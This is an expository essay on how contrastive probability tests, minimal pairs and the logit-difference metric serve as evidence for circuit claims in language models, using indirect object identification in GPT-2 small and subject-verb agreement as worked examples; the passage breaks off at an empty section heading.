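# Contrastive probability tests as evidence for claims about circuits in language models

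## Circuits, next-token scores and what a test is asked to prove

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers often try to find the part of a language model that performs some narrow task, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. They call that part a circuit. To check that they have found it, they usually run a contrastive test, which measures whether the model, or the circuit in isolation, scores the correct continuation of a prompt higher than a chosen wrong one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of circuit discovery, uses this test and passes a circuit if it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the incorrect one. The test is easy to run and its result is easy to read, but researchers have used such results to support claims of very different strength.

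### Logits and the components behind them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes one raw score for every token in that vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable. In interpretability papers, saying that a model "prefers" one word to another means only that the first word has the higher logit.

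Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer maintains a long vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to this vector in two stages. First, attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key from that position and each earlier one, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. A head "attends to" a word when much of its weight falls on that word. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms the content of each position separately.

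Later work credits this picture, with the residual stream as a shared channel that all components read from and add to, to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum. Normalisation steps aside, the stream after the last layer $L$ is

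$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting encoding, $a_k$ the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. The model multiplies $h_L$ by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits.

Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so for a given prompt, and up to a rescaling from the normalisation, the logit of any word is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the starting encoding. This is why it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributes to an answer. The head's term covers only its direct effect, though, because its output also changes what later components compute.

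### Circuits and ablation

The components of a language model can be treated as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. A circuit is a set of these nodes, and the edges among them, that a researcher claims is responsible for a given behaviour. In practice, researchers define the behaviour by a set of prompts that call for it.

Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) divides the same models in two ways. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are individual MLP neurons.

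Researchers test a circuit by switching components off, or ablating them. The rest of the network still needs input from an ablated component, so the experimenter must replace its usual output. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which may be why Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one other prompt.

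*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts and keep whatever is constant. For example, if a head outputs a name, its average output over many sentences with different names no longer identifies the name but still indicates that a name belongs there. A mean-ablated head therefore still performs part of its function, and which part depends on the reference prompts.

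The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter a great deal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation, while zero ablation caused near-total collapse in the larger models. But Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when an experimenter ablates the circuit, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates everything else. Neither result implies the other, and Barez and colleagues remark that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

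### Indirect object identification

The standard worked example is a grammatical task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject, which appears twice in the prompt while "Mary" appears once. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this kind of work, IOI is the most-replicated task in circuit-discovery research.

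Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, which they filled with random names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token. Each template has two versions, one that puts the indirect object first in the opening clause and one that puts the subject first. If the indirect object always came first, a model could get every prompt right by copying the first name.

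The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which favours the right name on nearly all such prompts. It is tiny by present standards: *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), another study of IOI, lists it at 124 million parameters, in 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues proposed that it solves the task with a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
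2. Discount any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads carries this out, mainly through three classes of head. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the token has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and feed it into the queries of the name mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to either "John". Name mover heads also act at the end of the prompt. They attend to names and copy them into the output. Because they attend less to "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

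The heads match the steps fairly loosely. Duplicate-token heads respond to repeated tokens in general (Wang and colleagues checked them on strings of random tokens), and no part of the circuit as described produces a list of names.

These three classes also cover only ten of the 26 heads, including one duplicate-token head with a blurry attention pattern. Six others, the previous-token and induction heads, detect the repetition in a different way. Eight are backup name movers, which take over the copying if an experimenter ablates the regular ones. The last two, the negative name movers, lower the scores of the names they attend to, including the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this might help the model hedge its predictions, but did not test it.

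Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, although its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, because they count each head only at the token positions where it acts. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. When they separately knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit is therefore a claim about which heads matter when all the MLPs are working. They left the role of the MLPs for later study.

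### Five claims

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a proposal for testing interpretations of this kind, starts from the question of how well an interpretation explains the phenomenon under study. For contrastive tests it helps to split that question up. A finding that "Mary" outscores "John", with or without some intervention on the model's internals, can appear in support of at least five claims. In rough order of strength they are:

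1. The model prefers the right answer. After the example sentence, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".
2. A component affects that preference. If an experimenter replaces the output of one name mover head with its output on a sentence about other people, the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks.
3. A sub-network suffices for the preference. With every attention head outside the 26 ablated, "Mary" still comes out ahead of "John".
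4. The sub-network runs a stated algorithm. The 26 heads arrive at "Mary" by finding the names, discounting the repeated one and outputting the other.
5. This is the only correct account. No other set of heads, and no other algorithm, explains the choice of "Mary" equally well.

A contrastive test can settle one of these claims without settling the next, so it matters which of them each test addresses.

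Preference by itself gives little information about what happens inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six get between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI prompts right. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, in the sense that swapping in those heads' activations from another prompt reliably changes the output to match that prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. (Three does not contradict the 26 that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. A few heads can be enough to redirect an answer while many more take part in working it out.)

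A component can affect the preference for "Mary" without having much to do with names. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in several models of two to four billion parameters. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit hurt accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the circuits and 5.4 with another. Components like these affect the choice of "Mary", but they also seem to affect nearly everything else the model does.

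Sufficiency is in one respect less demanding than its place in the list suggests, since a sub-network can be sufficient even if some of its heads contribute nothing. The model may also have other ways to reach the same answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe inferring "this is necessary" from "this is sufficient" as a common error in the field, along with moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit".

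The claim about an algorithm adds a description of what the heads compute. Besides the three steps, Wang and colleagues give a shorter version in their introduction, which is to predict the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The two versions give the same answer on every prompt from their templates. They give different answers on a passage where Mary also appears twice before John hands over the drink. Discounting repeated names then leaves no name to predict, whereas the shorter version still predicts Mary, because she is not the subject of the last clause. Even a perfect score on the original templates is therefore not evidence for one version over the other.

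A claim that an explanation is unique rules out every rival, including those nobody has proposed. An explanation is called identifiable when the evidence and criteria in use single it out. Joshi and colleagues argue that interventions on a model usually do not achieve this, and only narrow the possibilities to a class of explanations that the experiments cannot tell apart.

Papers do not always make clear which claim they intend. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper described a result from swapping activations as having found "the circuit". To reach this figure, the study mapped common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of causal claim, but some researchers surely use those verbs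 by convention. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology and do not take it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

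## What a minimal pair controls and what it leaves open

The weakest of the five claims is that a model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Researchers tested this well before they began looking for circuits, using minimal pairs, a method from linguistics. A minimal pair is two sentences or prompts that differ only in the feature under test, such as "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep". Linguists ask native speakers how acceptable such sentences are. A language model may answer that question badly for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as never having learned what "grammatical" means, so researchers usually compare the probabilities it gives to the two versions.

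### Subject-verb agreement

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied this test to English verbs. One of their examples begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. But the noun just before the verb is singular. Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, meaning a noun that stands between subject and verb and has the opposite number from the subject. The model passes if

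$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) > P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

Both probabilities come from the same prompt, so the preceding words are identical. The candidates are forms of the same verb in the same tense, which keeps the topic from favouring either. They differ in number, and so in whether the sentence is grammatical, but unavoidably also in how common they are. In the Wikipedia text that Linzen and colleagues used, 68% of subjects were singular, so a model that made no use of the prompt would do best by always choosing "is". The model passes if "are" is more probable than "is" by any margin, even if some third word is much more probable than both.

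The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a running state. An LSTM language model picked the wrong verb form in 6.8% of the test sentences. A comparison network that was given only the nouns in each sentence, but was trained directly to predict the verb's number, got fewer than 5% wrong. Most sentences are easy because the subject is often right next to its verb, but on the hardest sentences, which had several attractors, the language model did worse than chance. A much larger LSTM from Google, with about a billion parameters, still got 28.5% wrong when there was a single attractor.

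*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes LSTMs that learned only by predicting the next word and still chose the right forms for agreement with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. These results contradict the earlier conclusion by Linzen and colleagues that predicting the next word is not enough of a training signal for learning agreement. Their comparison with the noun-only network is still useful because it shows how high a model can score on ordinary sentences while capturing almost no syntax.

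### From one word to whole sentences

Comparing the probabilities of two next words works only if the error sits in one word and everything needed to detect it comes earlier. "Most students have ever lived here" breaks this condition. It differs from the acceptable "No students have ever lived here" in its first word, but nothing is wrong until "ever". *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) therefore compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs from templates to control the vocabulary and get enough examples of rare constructions.

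Whole-sentence probabilities also reflect other differences, though. On the simple "ever" pairs, a model that predicts each word from the previous four chose correctly only 6% of the time, presumably because "no students" is a rarer phrase than "most students". An LSTM chose correctly 40% of the time. Its word-by-word probabilities suggested that it was sensitive to the error at "ever", but not enough to offset the higher probability it had given the bad sentence's opening words.

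Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the best-known collection of such pairs, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one contrast. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number of entries from the benchmark's word list. In a sample judged by 20 native speakers per pair, the majority chose the intended answer 96.4% of the time. A large version of GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people and 50% for guessing.

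Studies differ in what they count as a pass. Warstadt and colleagues score whole sentences, and point out that a model can pass this way for the wrong reason. "Numerous" is far more likely after "are" than after "is", so a model could prefer "The cats are numerous" to "The cats is numerous" without preferring "are" after "The cats". They found that scoring whole sentences and scoring a single word mostly agree on average but diverge on some sets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, uses log-probability per token, which can change which sentence wins when the two split into different numbers of tokens. The IOI test has the same form as Linzen and colleagues' original test, with a single prompt and two candidate next words.

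*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences that are often implausible and have little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had an answer on plausibility. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so the oddness can't explain a preference between them. The lack of variety is still a problem, because one shortcut may solve a thousand pairs that share a structure.

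### Probability and grammaticality

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Extra tokens, rare words and unlikely topics lower it even when the sentence is grammatical, so we can't reliably judge grammaticality by setting a probability threshold instead of comparing pairs.

There is also an argument that no cut-off can work for all sentences. Marvin and Linzen note that a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001, and the same reasoning applies to any other threshold. However low the threshold, infinitely many grammatical sentences fall below it. (This doesn't rule out a threshold for sentences of one length, or for a score that corrects for length. Whether those work is an empirical question.)

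Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a formal account of why a matched comparison can succeed where a threshold fails. They suppose that each sentence in a body of text starts as a message, which the writer words either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string $s$ is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

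where $m$ is a message and $g$ is 1 if the wording is correct and 0 if it contains an error. They assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, and that errors have some small probability $\epsilon$ that varies little between messages. Now take a pair in which $s$ words $m$ correctly and $s'$ is the same message with one error. With some further assumptions about how errors are distributed,

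$$P(s) \approx (1-\epsilon)\,P(m), \qquad P(s') \approx \epsilon\,A\,P(m)$$

Here $A$ depends on how many different errors the writer could have made and on the probability of the messages that a single error could have turned into $s'$. Dividing one expression by the other cancels $P(m)$. So if $A$ is not too large, the grammatical sentence has the higher probability regardless of how likely the message $m$ was.

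Hu and colleagues treat $A$ as constant, and this assumption seems to be the weakest part of their account. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". The two strings differ by one letter, but a reader would probably take "The moon emerge" as a slip for "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon much more often than about several. The agreement example has a mild version of the same problem, because "The keys to the cabinet is" could be a slip in a sentence about one key.

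The account makes three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, and less strongly when the sentences are less closely matched in meaning. The results largely supported this in both languages. This isn't a demanding test, since almost any theory would predict a correlation between sentences that share nearly all their words.

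The second prediction is that the gap in log-probability within a pair should track the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both English and Chinese. Hu and colleagues also expected this relationship to weaken for loosely matched pairs, which it did in English but not clearly in Chinese, where they started with only 213 pairs.

Third, probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up and pooled. Hu and colleagues measured this as the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. They tried raw log-probability and four corrected versions, including ones that adjust for length and word frequency. None exceeded 0.75 for either GPT-2 or the much larger Llama-3-70B. On intact pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the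 time.

Other researchers had already taken this overlap as evidence against the models. Jennifer Hu and others had used minimal pairs to argue that language models align with human judgments. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this comparison holds people and models to different standards, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a partner. As Hu and colleagues report the argument, if probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate the good sentences from the bad. Hu and colleagues reply that a model can distinguish correct from incorrect wording perfectly well and still fail this test, because differences in message affect probability far more than differences in grammaticality do. They add that a fair test has to suit the system being tested.

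The reply seems right about the threshold, but another worry remains, which Li and Kim (2026) trace through several earlier critics in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in training text, so a preference for the grammatical sentence might reflect how likely that sentence is rather than anything resembling a rule of grammar.

Li and Kim looked for grammaticality in the models' activations instead. For each of 25 models, they averaged the last-layer activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They classified new sentences by whether their activations fell above or below a threshold along that direction. This worked on kinds of error that weren't used to find the direction, and to some extent across languages. They counted a direction as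 successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points, which is a fairly low bar. Still, the result suggests that the activations contain some information about grammaticality that sentence probability obscures. It doesn't show that a model uses this information when it predicts "are" or "is".

### Rules that pass the same pair

Even a perfectly matched pair leaves open how the model arrived at its preference. "The keys are" is the right choice under the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, but also under the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. Adding an attractor separates those two, and further pairs separate others:

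| Pair, correct verb first | Subject | Nearest noun | First noun | Always plural | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are/is | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinet are/is | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| The key to the cabinets is/are | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

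Of these five rules, only agreement with the subject gets every pair right. But so does a sixth rule, agreement with the nearest noun that isn't in a phrase starting with "to". That rule fails on "The farmer that the parents love swims", where it gives "swim". Each new pair can eliminate some rules, but no finite list of pairs eliminates every alternative to subject agreement.

Marvin and Linzen built their agreement sets from all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. On sentences like "The author that the minister likes laughs", their LSTM averaged 50%, which is chance, but its accuracy varied across the combinations. It was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, 51% when only the second was plural, 18% when only the first was plural, and 50% when both were plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun half the time and chose a singular verb the other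 half would score 100%, 50%, 0% and 50%. Marvin and Linzen likewise describe both interference from the nearer noun and a default preference for singular verbs.

Success can mislead in the same way. Warstadt and colleagues describe four BLiMP sets about clauses that begin with "that" or with a question word such as "what". A clause that begins with "what" has to leave something out ("what many waiters find"), while one that begins with "that" must not. The models mostly succeeded when the error in the bad sentence was leaving nothing out, and failed when the error was leaving something out. A model that had learned the general rule should have managed both, so someone who looked only at the sets with good scores would have credited the models with a rule they didn't have.

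### Pairs for circuit work

Testing a circuit requires a second kind of contrast, between prompts. "Mary" and "John" are two continuations of one prompt, so the model runs once and produces one set of activations. To find out which components matter, researchers insert activations from a run on a counterfactual prompt, which is an altered version of the original. How the prompt is altered determines what information the insertion can remove.

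For the original prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the obvious partner swaps the two names. There are two ways to do that, and a third option is to bring in three unrelated people:

| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | which name is repeated | the fact of a repeat; the repeated name comes second in the opening clause |
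| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | which name is repeated, and its place in the opening clause | the fact of a repeat; the whole opening clause |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | Alice or Bob | all the names; the fact of a repeat | the sentence frame |

The choice of partner prompt determines what the test can reveal about a duplicate-token head, which signals that a name has occurred before, and where. If the two names trade places throughout, the head's signal is the same in both prompts, because each contains a repeat and the repeated name came second. Inserting the head's output from one run into the other would then change nothing, and the head would look irrelevant even if the model depended on it. Swapping only the later name keeps the repeat but changes the position the head signals. With three unrelated names, there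 is no repeat to signal, so the head's contribution disappears.

Swapping only the later name also fails to test the previous-token heads. These models attend only to the current and earlier words, so everything they compute before the altered word is identical in the two runs. The previous-token heads act in the opening clause, where inserting activations from one run into the other changes nothing and so cannot show that the heads matter.

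Wang and colleagues took the averages for their mean ablation from prompts with three unrelated names, which is one reason their circuit includes the heads that detect repetition. But such prompts differ from the original in several ways at once. If inserting a head's output from one of them shrinks the lead of "Mary" over "John", the head might have been carrying the names themselves, the fact that one is repeated, or the position of the repeat. A partner such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" narrows this down, because it removes the repeat but keeps both candidate names.

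The partners also differ in what replaces the missing information. A prompt with the names swapped contains evidence for "John", so inserting its activations can reverse the model's preference. Inserting activations from a prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol should only weaken that preference, because the prompt contains no evidence for either name.

All of these prompts call for a person's name, so swapping activations between them, like mean ablation, largely preserves the information that a name comes next. Even if an experimenter disrupted that information, the scores for "Mary" and "John" might fall equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The agreement test has the same limit, since comparing "are" with "is" doesn't show how the model predicts that a verb comes next. To test how the model predicts a name in IOI, a researcher would need to pair the original prompt with one that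 doesn't call for a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John had a drink of", and compare "Mary" with a word like "water" instead of "John".

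## How the logit difference is computed and what it misses

A minimal-pair test records which of two words a model gives a higher probability. Circuit researchers usually also record by how much, because a single attention head can contribute to the right answer without determining it. Their standard measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct word minus the logit of a chosen incorrect one.

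### From softmax to log-odds

To get probabilities, softmax divides the exponential of every word's logit by the same total. The total cancels in a comparison of two words. For a correct word $c$ and an incorrect word $w$,

$$\frac{p_c}{p_w} = \frac{e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}}{e^{z_w}/\sum_j e^{z_j}} = e^{z_c - z_w}, \qquad \log\frac{p_c}{p_w} = z_c - z_w$$

So the logit difference is the log of the odds between the two words, and it is zero when they are equally probable.

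The difference doesn't depend on the logits of any other words, or on anything that adds the same amount to both logits, which can be an advantage. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head matters for IOI, but the logit difference doesn't include its effect because it doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John".

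To see what the logit difference leaves out, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and after the IOI prompt their logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 6 for "the". The table shows this starting point and three changes to it. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole set of probabilities has moved from the starting point.

| | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | Log-probability of Mary | Top word | KL divergence from start |
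|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 6 | 3 | 0.27 | −1.33 | the | 0 |
| Lower John by 2 | 5, 0, 6 | 5 | 0.27 | −1.32 | the | 0.015 |
| Raise Mary by 2 | 7, 2, 6 | 5 | 0.73 | −0.32 | Mary | 0.46 |
| Raise both names by 4 | 9, 6, 6 | 3 | 0.91 | −0.09 | Mary | 1.65 |

At the start, the odds of Mary over John are 20 to 1, but Mary's probability is only 0.27 and the model's top choice is "the". Lowering John's logit to 0 raises the difference from 3 to 5 but barely changes Mary's probability, because John's was only about 1%. Raising Mary's logit by 2 instead also gives a difference of 5, but makes Mary the top choice. Raising both original logits by 4 increases Mary's probability to 0.91 without changing the difference.

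### Dividing the difference among components

The logit difference also suits the way a transformer builds up its output. If $u_c$ and $u_w$ are the unembedding's vectors for the correct and incorrect words, then, apart from a constant,

$$z_c - z_w = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u_c - u_w)\cdot\Big(h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

As before, $h_0$ is the starting encoding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the heads and the MLP in layer $k$. The number $\sigma$ comes from the normalisation just before the unembedding and reflects how widely the entries of the stream vary. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the logit difference is the sum of separate contributions from each component. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution.

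Probabilities don't divide up like this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model does. At the starting point in the table, it would raise the probability of "Mary" by only 0.002. If "John" and "the" swapped logits, making "John" the main alternative to "Mary", the same component would raise that probability by 0.22.

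$\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales all the other contributions. Suppose a head writes nothing that favours either name, but removing it shrinks $\sigma$ by 10%. Direct attribution gives the head a contribution of zero, even though removing it would raise a logit difference of 3.56 to about 3.96.

This error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares direct attribution with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. In the original model, the two differed on average by about half the size of the true effect. The two methods agree exactly in a model without normalisation layers, and *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) had already shown that GPT-2 small can work without these layers after some extra training. However, the retrained model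 differs slightly from the original, so its exact attributions may not hold in the original.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the rescaling as the mildest of three errors for heads in early layers, since at any one step it affects all heads about equally and doesn't change their ranking. This holds in an ordinary run, but when a head is removed, the scale depends on which head is missing. The other two errors come from later layers. Later heads can amplify or cancel what a head has written, and a later MLP can turn a head's output into something that favours the answer when the output itself did not, in which case direct attribution gives the head no credit.

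Wang and colleagues knew about the scaling problem. They left out the final normalisation when they plotted how strongly the name movers write each name, because the approximations they tried were complicated and gave similar plots.

### GPT-2 small's scores on IOI

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 IOI prompts and ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of them. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%.

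A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. If Mary has half the probability on a prompt, John has between 1% and 2%, and the rest goes to words that are neither name. The IOI score doesn't measure how the model ranks those words.

Another test by Wang and colleagues shows how much the logit difference can miss. They added a sentence that mentioned John once more, which left Mary as the only name that didn't repeat. The mean logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, while the mean probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. Most of that gain presumably came from words other than John, because John's probability was already low.

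A mean probability of 49% also doesn't measure how often the right name is the model's top choice, since a word can come first with 30% or second with 45%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They had GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts by repeatedly choosing the most probable token, and counted a prompt as correct if the first word-like token matched the right name exactly. The model got 79.7% right, and the figure ranged from 79.7% to 85.7% across five versions of the prompt set.

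Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. A model passes Wang and colleagues' test if it scores Mary above John, and He and colleagues also compared only the two names. To pass Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, the model has to score Mary above nearly the whole vocabulary. The prompts differ too, so scoring alone doesn't explain the gap between 99.3% and 79.7%, but the figures don't contradict each other.

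GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. One possible reason is that "the keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the house". If so, Mary may still have been well ahead of John on those prompts, and the logit difference would not have revealed the failures. The accuracy figure can't confirm this because predicting "the" and predicting "John" both count as failures.

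### Other measures and their failures

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the logit difference with several alternatives. The simplest is the logit of the correct word alone. But logits have no natural zero, so adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary raises this score without changing any probability.

Log-probability removes that ambiguity. It is the correct word's logit minus a total over the vocabulary:

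$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Mary's log-probability compares Mary with every word at once, so it changes when the logit for "the" rises or falls. But it can't separate a component that favours Mary over John from one that raises both names. It also saturates, meaning that it barely changes once the answer is nearly certain. In the last row of the table, Mary's log-probability is −0.09 and can't rise above 0, however much the logit increases.

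Plain probability has both of these problems and is also far from linear in the logits. For a small change in the correct word's logit, its probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c)$$

which peaks at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards zero at either end. Adding 2 to Mary's logit takes her from 0.27 to 0.73 in the table. Had her logit started at 0 instead of 5, the same addition would have taken her from 0.002 to 0.018. A component can therefore look important on this measure mainly because the other components have already brought the answer close to even.

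Accuracy records only whether the correct word ranks first. Most components contribute a little, so ablating any one of them may not change the top word. If ablating one modest contributor does change it, that component can wrongly appear to be solely responsible for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to find components, but consider it reasonable for confirming a finished circuit, since researchers often care most about whether the model gets the answer right.

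Rank, probability, log-probability and logit difference can respond differently to the same intervention, as in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Inserting activations at successive layers made the answer's rank jump around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. The log-probability levelled off after that. Someone looking for the layer where the model settles on its answer could choose a different one depending on the metric.

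KL divergence compares all the probabilities before and after an intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities. The measure registers any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. When researchers use it to compare a circuit with the full model, the circuit scores better for copying the model's mistakes. In the table, the measure ranks two of the changes in the opposite order from the logit difference. Raising both names doesn't change the logit difference but gives the largest divergence, while lowering John adds 2 to the logit difference and gives almost no divergence.

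Logit difference and KL divergence can give similar results in practice. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies vectors that, when added to a model's activations, make it more or less likely to refuse a request. Because such a vector could have effects that a logit difference misses, the paper also used a version of KL divergence that measures whether an intervention moves the output towards one reference run and away from another. The results differed only marginally, so the paper kept the logit difference as its main measure.

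The logit difference can suggest that an intervention has partly restored an answer when it has only broken the model, a failure Heimersheim and Nanda call particularly concerning. For example, an experimenter might take a prompt on which John is the right answer and insert activations from the original prompt to restore the preference for Mary. Mary's logit starts 3.56 below John's, and a full restoration would put it 3.56 above. If the insertion instead breaks the model and leaves every word equally probable, the difference becomes 0, which looks like half of a full restoration even though Mary's probability is close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately.

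When a task has more than two possible answers, researchers must also choose what to subtract. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a model pick one of ten confidence levels, such as "Highly likely". The logit difference is the logit of the level the model originally chose minus the mean logit of the other nine. This difference can stay positive even when one of the other levels has a higher logit than the original. For example, if the original level has a logit of 5, one alternative has 6 and the other eight have 0, the difference is still above 4. The study also reports how often the top token changes, which would detect such cases.

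### Changing the measure in GPT-2 XL

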